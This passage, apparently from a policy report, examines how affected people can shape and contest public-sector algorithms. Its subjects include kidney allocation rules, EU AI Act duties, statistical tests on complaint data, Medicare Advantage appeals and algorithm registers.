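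The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Committees of transplant professionals, patients and donors draft a proposal, analysts simulate its effects, and the public comments before the OPTN's board votes. The network then monitors the results and may revise the rule.

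David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the decade of argument behind the formula that took effect in 2014. An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many years of life a transplant would add. This would have gained the most years of life from the available kidneys, but moved many of them from older patients to younger ones. The network dropped the plan after strong objections. The final formula gives priority to patients with the longest expected survival only for the best fifth of kidneys.

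The new rule also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of the day a patient joined the list. Dialysis Patient Citizens' *OPTN UNOS Approves New Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation Policy* welcomed this because some patients never receive the education about transplants that would lead them to sign up. A simulation could estimate who would gain from the earlier date but could not establish that it was fairer.

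Robinson credits four practices: participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. Later events show how much depends on auditing. In a further revision, OPTN (2019) proposed giving priority to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, so that access would depend less on where a patient joined the list. Some organisations commenting on HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) blamed wider sharing for delays and wasted kidneys. The association of organisations that collect donated organs said that equity seemed to have improved at the expense of usable kidneys.

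The same document describes the intended successor, "continuous distribution", which would replace fixed categories with a single score. Each patient would get a rating on attributes such as medical urgency, and published weights would determine how much each rating counted. According to OPTN (2025), the kidney committee first set goals for the attributes and then chose several optimised policies for detailed simulation. According to *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, a faster simulator cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, so the committee could compare thousands of policies on an interactive website.

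Simulation didn't settle the aims. In September 2023, well into the project, the board told the committee to pursue further goals, including fewer unused kidneys and less allocation out of sequence (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024*, 2024). In allocation out of sequence, the organisation placing a kidney skips people on the ranked list, usually to find a hospital that will accept the kidney before it deteriorates. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that this happened to 4,595 kidneys in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. The median list position at which skipping began fell from 393 to 28, which suggests that organisations now often skip people before they know that a kidney is hard to place.

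Organisations were increasingly bypassing the list whose order the public had spent years debating. HRSA announced in *Modernization in Action* that all new work on continuous distribution would pause until the network had dealt with this. In a public comment in March 2025, Emma Roberts, who was waiting for a transplant, had begged the network to move ahead and deal with out-of-sequence allocation inside the new system, rather than repair the old one before replacing it.

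By January 2026, a working group had drafted three proposals, including a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). The OPTN (2026) board summary for that month states that the public could comment only after the board's leaders, HRSA and its lawyers had reviewed the proposals. For lungs, the board changed the rules by emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months, according to its February summary. In a letter that month, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that officials appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous recommendations, and asked how expert advice had been used.

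Oversight of the network stalled during the government shutdown of October 2025, according to Axios' *Organ transplant network oversight stalled due to shutdown* (2025). GAO, the audit office of Congress, has criticised the health department for lacking detailed plans to fix the problems it identified, including unfair allocation. HRSA awarded a contract in July 2026 to support the committees and monitor policies after they take effect.

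The kidney case is strong evidence that public argument can change a system's aims, because objections defeated a proposal that would have saved the most years of life. It is much weaker evidence that an agreed rule will determine outcomes, because hospitals also decide which patients to list and which kidneys to accept. One study that ABC News describes found about a 16-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly patients get a kidney. Similarly, a panel in the city could agree on a threshold and then find that most of the harm came from how investigators treated people after the system flagged them.

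### What Article 27 requires

EU law will soon require the city to write down some of these choices, but not to get anyone's agreement to them. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of most high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or price life and health insurance. From December 2027 it will apply to public benefits, as will deployers' other duties.

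The city would have to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the model, which groups the model is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the model and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would have to send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act and update the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases, it could rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the developer, who may have had no contact with claimants.

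The article itself does not require the city to consult affected people. Consultation appears only in recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups "where appropriate". The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most deployers to involve such representatives as far as possible and to give them six weeks to respond, but negotiators dropped this duty.

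An official could therefore complete the assessment without speaking to a claimant. Article 27 also doesn't set a level of harm at which the city must give up the model, so a city that honestly forecast 820 needless investigations could still comply. The assessment is still useful to claimants because the city must name the affected groups and the risks, and a claimants' group can press it to add the threshold, the expected errors for each group and the conditions for stopping use of the model.

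### From an agreed rule to a monitored limit

Suppose the panel and the department agree on the high threshold, with three conditions. Staff can enforce a condition only if it includes a number, a way to measure it and what to do if the condition isn't met.

| What they agreed | Limit | Response if the city exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Needless investigations stay close to the forecast of 280 a year | 320 a year | The head of benefits raises the threshold |
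| No group bears much more than its share | No group's rate is more than twice the overall rate | Staff stop using the score for that group |
| Nobody loses a home because of a check | No payment is more than ten working days late | The city pays at once and finishes the check afterwards |

Even the first limit requires both a value judgement and a technical one. The panel decides that about 280 needless investigations are tolerable. A statistician can then point out that, if the forecast is right, chance alone would push the count above 300 in about one year in nine, but above 320 in fewer than one in 100. Setting the alarm at 320 avoids most false alarms without changing what the panel agreed to.

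The wording of a limit needs as much care as the number, because a manager could meet the first limit by calling some investigations "enquiries". The transplant network has a similar problem. One of the working group's three drafts defines an "offer", because it is hard to tell whom an organisation has skipped without agreeing on what counts as offering someone a kidney.

When the city exceeds a limit, staff should carry out the agreed response without waiting for the panel. The panel needs to meet again when the reasons for its agreement no longer hold. For example, a better model might find 60 more errors but lead to 120 more needless investigations, and people who rejected nine needless investigations for each extra error found might accept two. The city might start withholding payments that it used to make during checks. Applicants might report a harm that nobody had forecast, or the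 department might exceed the same limit year after year.

Panel members can also change their minds when none of this has happened. The Amsterdam participants wanted to be able to withdraw their consent to data collection and to have to renew it actively. The city could similarly make the panel's approval of the model expire after two years. The department would then have to make the case for continuing to use it, whereas a right to request a review would leave it to claimants to challenge the model.

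*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared checkpoints throughout a system's life and a right of veto for the communities it affects. The proposal draws on workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil society advocates, but it has not yet been shown to work in a public office. One participant advised that monthly meetings can continue only if the budget covers childcare and travel. The city should set that money aside when it buys the model, since it will be harder to find once the department wants to avoid a review.

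Reopening a rule also has a drawback, as Emma Roberts's comment shows, because people still live under the old rule while officials reconsider it. The city's agreement should therefore specify what happens in the meantime, for example that the department will keep paying applicants during checks until the panel has decided. This protects the people least able to wait and gives the department a reason to finish the review.

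## Turning appeals and complaints into evidence about the system

Even if claimants help set the threshold, the city's model will flag some sound applications, and reviewers will refuse some of those. An appeal can correct one of these refusals. Comparing many appeals can also uncover a fault that would otherwise keep causing similar refusals, but only if somebody has the job of comparing them.

### One appeal from start to finish

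The cleaner first learns of her refusal from a letter. She needs to know which payroll entry the department relied on, because she can disprove an entry but not a high score. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says organisations should give reasons specific to the person instead of a general description of the system. The reasons should include the factors that contributed to the decision and whether another organisation's data influenced it, which would lead the cleaner to the payroll records. The organisation should at the same time explain how to challenge the decision.

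The applicant sends her payslips and explains that one agency reported late. Someone with the power to change the outcome then reviews the case. According to the ICO, this person should be trained, see both the original data and the new evidence, and record how they reviewed the decision. The city should ideally choose a caseworker who had no part in the refusal and have them read the payslips before the score.

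If she wins, the department should send her the missing payment and reimburse her for any late fee her landlord charged. It should also correct the payroll entry, because the model may otherwise flag her again next month. Finally, it should relabel her file so that the developer doesn't train the next version on it as a bad application.

Under the UK rules, the department has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex, but the cleaner's rent is due in a week. To help her, the city would have to decide within days or pay her while it reviews the case.

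### Rights to reasons and review

*Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026), a guide for local government, lists the rights to obtain human intervention in a solely automated decision, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) of the GDPR sets these as minimum safeguards for decisions based on a contract or the person's explicit consent. Benefit decisions are usually based on a statute instead. Under the wording reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, that statute must lay down suitable safeguards, so an applicant's rights may depend on national law.

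The UK replaced that article through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new Article 22C keeps the three older rights and adds an explicit right to information about the decision, without which a person may not know there is anything to appeal against. Ministers can make regulations that add safeguards, declare particular measures inadequate, or define what counts as meaningful human involvement. The police can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision themselves with meaningful human involvement.

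None of these rights apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, even if a caseworker reviewed them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

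Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues that explanations must nevertheless enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The cleaner could do so if told that "the payroll records show twice the income on your form", but not if told only that "an AI tool assisted our officer". As AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains, Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already entitle the person to an explanation.

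It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 of the AI Act yet. The article is in the Act's part on remedies, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that those rules are among the ones postponed to December 2027.

### From separate complaints to a pattern

Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 400 applications in a year and 100 of those applicants complain (all the city's figures are illustrative). People with more than one employer make up 20% of applicants but 35 of the 100 complainants. Five staff handle the complaints, so each sees about seven from this group and could resolve them all correctly without noticing that the group is overrepresented.

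The ICO tells organisations to analyse the outcomes of their reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. A high reversal rate doesn't reveal whom the fault affects, though. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to find out from the reports alone. Most earlier research on challenging algorithms, they observe, is about changing the outcome for one person. Their method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population, using these quantities:

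- *G* is a group, here the people with more than one employer. Groups can overlap.
- μ⁰<sub>G</sub> is the group's share of everyone subject to the system, here 0.20. The organisation must know this figure.
- μ<sub>G</sub> is the probability that a report comes from the group, which the city can only estimate from the reports so far. Here the estimate is 0.35.
- β is a factor that the people running the test choose. They want an alarm if μ<sub>G</sub> is greater than β × μ⁰<sub>G</sub>.

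The observed ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.20 = 1.75. But 35 complaints out of 100 might partly reflect chance, and staff who check the ratio every week will eventually see one that is misleadingly high by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore need a test that stays reliable however often staff check it.

### Betting against the innocent explanation

A gambler starts with €1 and, before each new report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The odds are set so that she can't expect to make money if the group's share of reports is no more than β × μ⁰<sub>G</sub>. If she gets rich anyway, the share is probably higher than that.

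Dai and colleagues track the logarithm of her money, ω. It starts at zero, and report number *t* changes it to

ω<sub>t</sub> = ω<sub>t−1</sub> + ln(1 + λ<sub>t</sub> × (x<sub>t</sub> − β × μ⁰<sub>G</sub>))

Here x<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ<sub>t</sub>, is between 0 and 1. The method sets λ<sub>t</sub> using only earlier reports and raises it when the group keeps appearing in them more often than expected.

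Suppose the city chooses β = 1.25, so that β × μ⁰<sub>G</sub> = 0.25, and the bet stays at 0.4. A complaint from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3, and any other complaint multiplies it by 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9. If exactly a quarter of complaints come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1, so she has no reason to expect a profit.

By Ville's inequality, if the innocent explanation is true, the chance that her €1 ever grows to €(1/α) is at most α. To limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the threshold is €20. If the city tests 20 groups at once, it divides the 5% among them, and each gambler has to reach €400. In general, the alarm sounds when ω reaches ln(number of groups ÷ α).

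That 5% covers all 20 groups for as long as the test runs, whereas the quarterly tests described earlier would produce about one false alarm every quarter. But the test can be slow. If 35% of complaints come from the group, the gambler in this example needs roughly 260 complaints in total to reach €400. The city gets 100 a year, so it would wait more than two and a half years. Ten cities of the same size that used the same model could pool their complaints and reach €400 in about three months, provided the fault was in the model and not in one city's payroll data.

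### From a share of complaints to a level of risk

An alarm shows that a group complains more than its share. To conclude that the system harms that group more, the city has to make an assumption about who complains.

Let *Y* mean that a person suffers the harm and *R* that the person reports. The group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate:

RR<sub>G</sub> = Pr(Y | G) ÷ Pr(Y)

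Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports per case of harm, for the whole population and for the group:

ρ = Pr(R) ÷ Pr(Y) and ρ<sub>G</sub> = Pr(R | G) ÷ Pr(Y | G)

Solving these for the two rates of harm and dividing one by the other gives

RR<sub>G</sub> = [Pr(R | G) ÷ Pr(R)] ÷ [ρ<sub>G</sub> ÷ ρ]

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals μ<sub>G</sub> ÷ μ⁰<sub>G</sub>, the ratio the test is about. If the test establishes that this ratio is at least β, and the group produces at most *b* times as many reports per case of harm as the population does, then

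RR<sub>G</sub> ≥ β ÷ b

With a ratio of 1.75 and over-reporting of at most 25%, the risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

We can choose figures for the city to match. Suppose 5.6% of the 2,000 people with more than one employer are wrongly refused, or 112 people, compared with 4% of all applicants. A quarter of all those wrongly refused complain, but the proportion in this group is 25% higher, at 31.25%, so the group makes 35 complaints.

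The figure of 1.4 holds only if the test raised an alarm with β set at 1.75. An alarm with β at 1.25 would show only that the group's risk is above average. The limit on over-reporting is also a guess unless someone checks it. If a claimants' union urged its many members in two jobs to complain, *b* might be 2, and the same ratio of 1.75 would not be evidence of extra harm.

Sometimes the city wants to know how many members of a group the system harms, not how the group compares with others. Suppose harmed members report at *h* times the population's average reporting rate and unharmed members at *u* times, with *h* greater than *u*. If *I* is the share of the group that suffers harm, its ratio is h × I + u × (1 − I), and therefore

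I = (ratio − u) ÷ (h − u)

In Dai and colleagues' example, the ratio is at least 1.5, *h* is 2 and *u* is 1, so at least half the group has suffered harm. Nobody can work out *h* and *u* from the reports themselves.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They took the reports from the US government's database of suspected side effects, in the order it received them in 2021, and divided the vaccinated population into 29 groups by age and sex. They accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm and set β at 2, assuming that people without the condition would not report it at more than twice the average reporting rate in any group.

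The betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. The vaccine was only just becoming available to most of those boys at the time. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk, and Dai and colleagues think a live test might have found this with less data than those studies used.

It was an easy case in some ways. They knew which side effect to search for, although case studies might have suggested it in early 2021. Health professionals and manufacturers also have to report to this database, so it doesn't depend entirely on patients' reports.

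The mortgage test was harder. Journalists had found large racial disparities in US lending in 2019, even among applicants whose debts were low relative to their income. Dai and colleagues used applications to three of the largest lenders and counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No complaints database existed, so they simulated one using three assumptions about which refused applicants would report. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings.

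| Who reports | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 (no alarm in one run) | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people in financial trouble | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

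The groups that the test flagged first had been harmed at well above the average rate, even when most reports came from people whom the lender may have had good reason to refuse. With a higher β, the test took between 11 and 26 times as long to flag a group. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which their method allows without new data. They also tried a quicker, approximate test, but it can be much less accurate. With β at 1.6 and reports mostly from people in financial trouble, it first flagged groups whose risk was on average only 1.05 times the norm.

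All three assumptions tie reporting to people's finances. None allows for one racial group being more afraid to complain than another in the same financial position, which is the main worry in a benefits office.

### When the people harmed stay silent

Suppose the model harms people with more than one employer at twice the average rate, but they are half as likely as the average person to complain about it. Many of them work shifts, and some worry that a complaint will draw attention to their claim.

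| | More than one employer | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 160 (8%) | 240 (3%) |
| Complaints | 20 (12.5% of those harmed) | 80 (33% of those harmed) |

The group makes up 20% of applicants and 20% of complainants, so its ratio is exactly 1 and the test doesn't flag a problem. Waiting for more complaints will only make the city more certain that the ratio is 1. If the group were a quarter as likely to complain as the average person, it would look like one of the groups the system treats best.

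The bound derived above remains correct, but it only shows that a high ratio can reveal harm, provided the city can estimate the most the group might over-report. A low ratio doesn't show that the system is fair unless the city also knows that the group doesn't under-report. A department that publishes "no disproportionate complaints from any group" as proof of fairness has not ruled out under-reporting.

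### Medicare Advantage appeals

The United States has unusually good figures on how few people appeal. They come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover for older and disabled people. About 33 million people were enrolled in 2024. The insurers won't pay for many treatments unless they have approved them first, and some use AI to review the requests. The published figures don't separate out the decisions in which AI played a part.

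According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers wholly or partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals (about 380,000).

We can learn almost nothing from these figures about the other 3.6 million denials. The share of all denials open to reversal could be anywhere from about 9%, if all of those were sound, to 98%, if none were. People with strong cases or determined doctors are presumably more likely to appeal, so the 80.7% success rate is a poor guide to the rest. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because, as KFF notes, the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal.

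A random sample can narrow this range. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) randomly sampled 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, physicians examined the medical records in some of them, and 13% of the denied requests turned out to meet Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, patients appealed against 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. The sample and the appeals figures don't measure quite the same thing, but using the appeal success rate as the error rate would have given a figure about six times too high, and counting only successful appeals might have missed half the errors.

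Success rates also depend on the service and the insurer. In June 2024, insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. For long-term care hospitals, the figure was 36%, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests*. Across 2024, Kaiser's patients appealed only 1.6% of denials and won about half of those appeals, while Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials its patients appealed.

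KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers than earlier ones and leave out urgent requests, so they don't show that reversals have become rarer. They are less informative than the earlier figures in one respect, because the new rules require insurers to publish the percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports reversing 0% doesn't have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

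Medicare Advantage has a useful safeguard that automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. Two other kinds of US health plan without this rule reversed a smaller share of appealed denials (47% and 43%). KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that insurers consider the first appeal more carefully when they know an outside reviewer may check it. The plans also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

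### Appealing alone or together

LeadingAge, an association of organisations that care for older people, heard from its nursing home members that insurers were refusing skilled nursing care to more and more long-term residents. No individual appeal would have revealed this trend. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* recounts that the association asked the inspector general to find out whether the same thing was happening elsewhere.

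HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined prior authorization requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 40% of requests for nursing home residents and 11% of the others. They may have had reasons, as some told the inspector general that residents could get therapy in their nursing home or were too ill to take part in it every day. But the gap still needed explaining, and counting appeals would not have established it, because patients appealed only 18% of the denials.

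Half the requests went through naviHealth, a contractor that LeadingAge says uses an algorithm, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. LeadingAge takes this as evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong. The data can't support that conclusion, because the 97% excludes denials that nobody appealed, and insurers reversed almost as large a share of all appealed denials. NaviHealth's higher denial rate, 14% against 11% for the insurers' own staff, is a better reason to investigate, though naviHealth may have handled different patients. LeadingAge's members also had a financial reason to speak up because they earn money from the care in question, and benefit claimants seldom have an ally with such an incentive.

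In her appeal, the cleaner asks the department to pay her, while a claimants' group can bring a collective challenge asking it to stop treating a payroll total as proof of income, which would also help people who never appeal. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that participation needs this kind of outside opposition because whoever runs a consultation chooses the agenda and the participants. Their argument is theoretical and mainly about AI companies, but the conditions they set out also apply to the city.

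The first condition is that people must be able to organise. This is difficult when the fault is hidden, as they point out, because people don't know they have anything in common. The cleaner has never met the other 111 or 159 people with the same problem, and only the department has their names. It can't hand those out, but it can print the phone number of a claimants' group on every refusal letter. The second condition is separation of powers, which here means that the officials who bought the model shouldn't have the last word on a complaint about it. The third is information that doesn't depend on the department's account of itself. Claimants can gather this from their own cases or obtain it through an outside audit.

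Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, provides a formal route for such complaints. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant need not be affected, so an advice centre could file one complaint covering 40 clients' cases. The European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms that complainants can still use any other legal remedy available to them.

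The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy. The complaint also has to allege a breach of the Act, and the deployers' duties for benefit systems are still postponed. The Commission's AI Office has a complaint form for certain systems, but complaints about other systems go to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A benefit claimant who complains to the Office will therefore probably be redirected to a national authority.

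### Finding the people who don't complain

A random check starts from the department's list of refusals, so it includes people who never complained and can measure under-reporting. Suppose staff pick refusals at random until they have found 40 wrongful ones among people with more than one employer and 40 among everyone else. They then look up who complained, and find five people in the first group and 13 in the second. With samples this small, chance could explain some of the difference, but the city now has evidence about *b* instead of a guess. It can also phone the 35 people in the first group who didn't complain and ask why.

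Random checks and appeals can't replace each other. The ICO states that spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the review. People who complain can also explain why a refusal was wrong, which a random check of the file may not reveal.

Outreach can bring in some of the missing complaints. The department could translate its letters, phone a few refused applicants every week, or let advice workers report a problem without naming the client. Each of these changes who complains, and the test can't distinguish that from a change in who suffers harm. If an advice centre helped 15 more people with two employers to complain, that group's share in the last example would rise from 20 out of 100 complaints to 35 out of 115, and its ratio from 1 to 1.52, even though the model was no worse than before. The city should therefore record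 when each effort began and use random checks to find out whether wrongful refusals have increased.

Neither method reaches people who were too discouraged to apply. If food banks or advice centres hear from them, those reports should go to the analyst who counts the appeals.

Once the analyst has found the late payroll reports, the department can search its records for every refusal in which one employer's payments for two months appeared in the same month. It should reopen all of them without waiting for appeals. In the group that was half as likely to complain, 20 of the 160 people had done so, and the search lets the department find and pay the other 140.

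## What outsiders can see and test

The department could find those 140 people because it holds the payroll records. A claimants' group that suspects the same fault has only its members' letters and whatever the city publishes, and it may not know what else to ask for.

### Why the source code is not enough

The case of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, suggests that outsiders who request source code would often learn too little from it. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), DUO used simple rules from 2012 to 2023 to help it verify grants. The rules were based on the type of education, the student's age and how far the student lived from their parents. Anyone could have read them quickly without seeing that they discriminated indirectly against students with a non-European migration background. Auditors with access to data established this, and a €61 million compensation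 plan followed, with refunds for more than 10,000 students.

A trained model's code reveals even less, because the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from past cases. In the invented city, the code might show that the model adds up payments by calendar month, but it wouldn't show how often employers report late, where the department set the threshold or whether reviewers phone anyone. People who want to influence the system need different information at each stage.

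| Stage | What participants need to know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the city buys a model | Its purpose and the alternatives | Argue against using a model at all |
| During design | Which records it uses, and what is wrong with them | Point out that payroll reports can be late |
| Before launch | Expected errors for each group at each threshold | Negotiate a limit |
| While it runs | How often reviewers override it, how often they were right, and every change to the model, the threshold or staff instructions | Judge whether the original forecast still holds |
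| After decisions | Complaints and reversals, sorted by cause | Check that a repair worked |

Claimants who learn of the model only after the city signs the contract are too late to use the first row. The figures also need dates, because an error rate from January may describe a version the developer replaced in March.

### What algorithm registers leave out

An algorithm register is a public list in which an authority describes the algorithms it uses. It is supposed to give outsiders some information without their having to ask. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a later count of 34 registers in the EU alone.

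Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries, looking for 23 kinds of information. Every register listed the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, but only the US inventory had a field for how to appeal. Only the Dutch and US registers had fields for risks, and only the French and US ones had fields for outside evaluation. In most of these countries, someone in the cleaner's position could learn from the register that a system exists but not how to challenge it.

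Agencies don't always fill in the fields a register contains. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies filled in only 55% of the entries. Argentina's has a perfect completion rate because it covers only five fields. The Dutch national Algorithm Register lists an algorithm that selects people for a healthcare insurance refund as "impactful" and in use, but the "impact assessment" field in its entry contains only "Field not filled in". Peljto and colleagues found that the fields for data protection assessments on Germany's federal platform were empty for every system they examined, with no reason given. They cite a recommendation that authorities should have to justify each gap. If an authority had to state that it hadn't done an assessment, claimants could at least object to that.

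Public registers may omit the most controversial systems. According to research that Peljto and colleagues review, the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers mostly covered uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* reports that Rotterdam's auditors identified more than 60 possibly risky algorithms in 2024, some of them very advanced, while the city's public register listed 20 that September. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) calls for registration to become mandatory for Dutch government bodies.

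The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Peljto and colleagues explain that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public can't see, although the people subject to them are among those least able to refuse. The database was not yet available when they carried out their audit. It will also cover only what the Act counts as AI. The European Commission's guidelines include expert systems in that definition but exclude simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, and the Commission accepts that no exhaustive list is possible. A simple scoring formula can therefore stop someone's benefits without appearing in the database. Registering every system that affects a decision, whatever the technique, would make more sense for applicants.

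### Mapping a welfare tool in a Dutch city

de Troya and colleagues, at the Delft University of Technology, tested how much outsiders could learn from a register that already had a fairly detailed entry. The city, which they don't name, lists 18 systems in use and two that it has retired. Unlike the invented city's model, Avola, the welfare tool they examined, doesn't learn from past cases but applies the written benefit rules, which its makers have turned into software. The register describes its data, its legal basis and the complaints procedure, and states that the caseworker makes the final decision.

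The researchers used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the safety engineering of industries such as aviation and energy. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control, which can happen even when no single part has broken. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits.
2. Draw the system in layers, from lawmakers and managers down to the caseworker and the claim. Arrows pointing down stand for control, such as instructions and approvals, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback, such as error reports and complaints.
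3. Take each control action and ask how it could do harm. Somebody might fail to act when needed, act when they shouldn't, act too late or stop too soon.
4. Work out what circumstances would lead to that failure, and follow them through to the loss.

Applied to the invented city, the third and fourth steps might produce this:

| Control action | How it could go wrong | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
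| The reviewer pays a claim despite the flag | He refuses it instead | He has twelve minutes and would need a supervisor's approval |
| The reviewer pays a claim despite the flag | He pays after the rent is due | The payslips take a week to arrive |
| The department tells the developer to correct the model | It never does | Nobody has added up the complaints |
| The head of benefits suspends the model | She waits too long | Too few staff remain to work without it |

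In the Dutch study, six of the eight participants marked up a large printed diagram that the researchers had drawn mainly from the register. The researchers merged the six maps and did the rest of the analysis themselves. They found several hazards that the register alone would not have revealed.

A civil society participant pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers make the final decision. Caseworkers might be short of time, and those who depart from Avola's recommendation might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. They may also trust the tool because it seems to just apply the law. If official records are out of date, a caseworker in this position could approve a refusal that follows the rules but rests on wrong facts.

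Complaint handling was another weak point. Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, and according to its own fundamental rights assessment, the city didn't track error metrics. A mistake that affects many people could therefore look like a series of unrelated ones, and the developer would never receive a request to correct it.

The register recorded only that the city had carried out the fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment because municipal staff cooperated. Whoever completed it had answered a question about which measures of error the city used by writing that error happens, but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The assessment also mentioned "legal tests" without explaining what they tested. An ombudsman or a group preparing a court case would have found no evidence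 in it of whether the software applied the law correctly.

No one observed these hazards causing harm, though. The researchers found no evidence of fundamental rights violations in the assessment, and they acknowledge that the developer may have tested the tool rigorously without the city recording it. No caseworker, applicant or developer took part, so the pressure to agree with Avola remains one participant's reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion. One tool and six maps are too few to show how common such gaps are, or whether another six people would have found the same ones. The study does provide questions that a city could answer at little expense, starting with how many of Avola's recommendations are wrong.

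### Who reads a register

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled whom registers are for. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. An applicant wants to know what happened to her claim and an ombudsman needs the test results, so one short entry is unlikely to satisfy both. One of the ombudsman's staff in the Delft study said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

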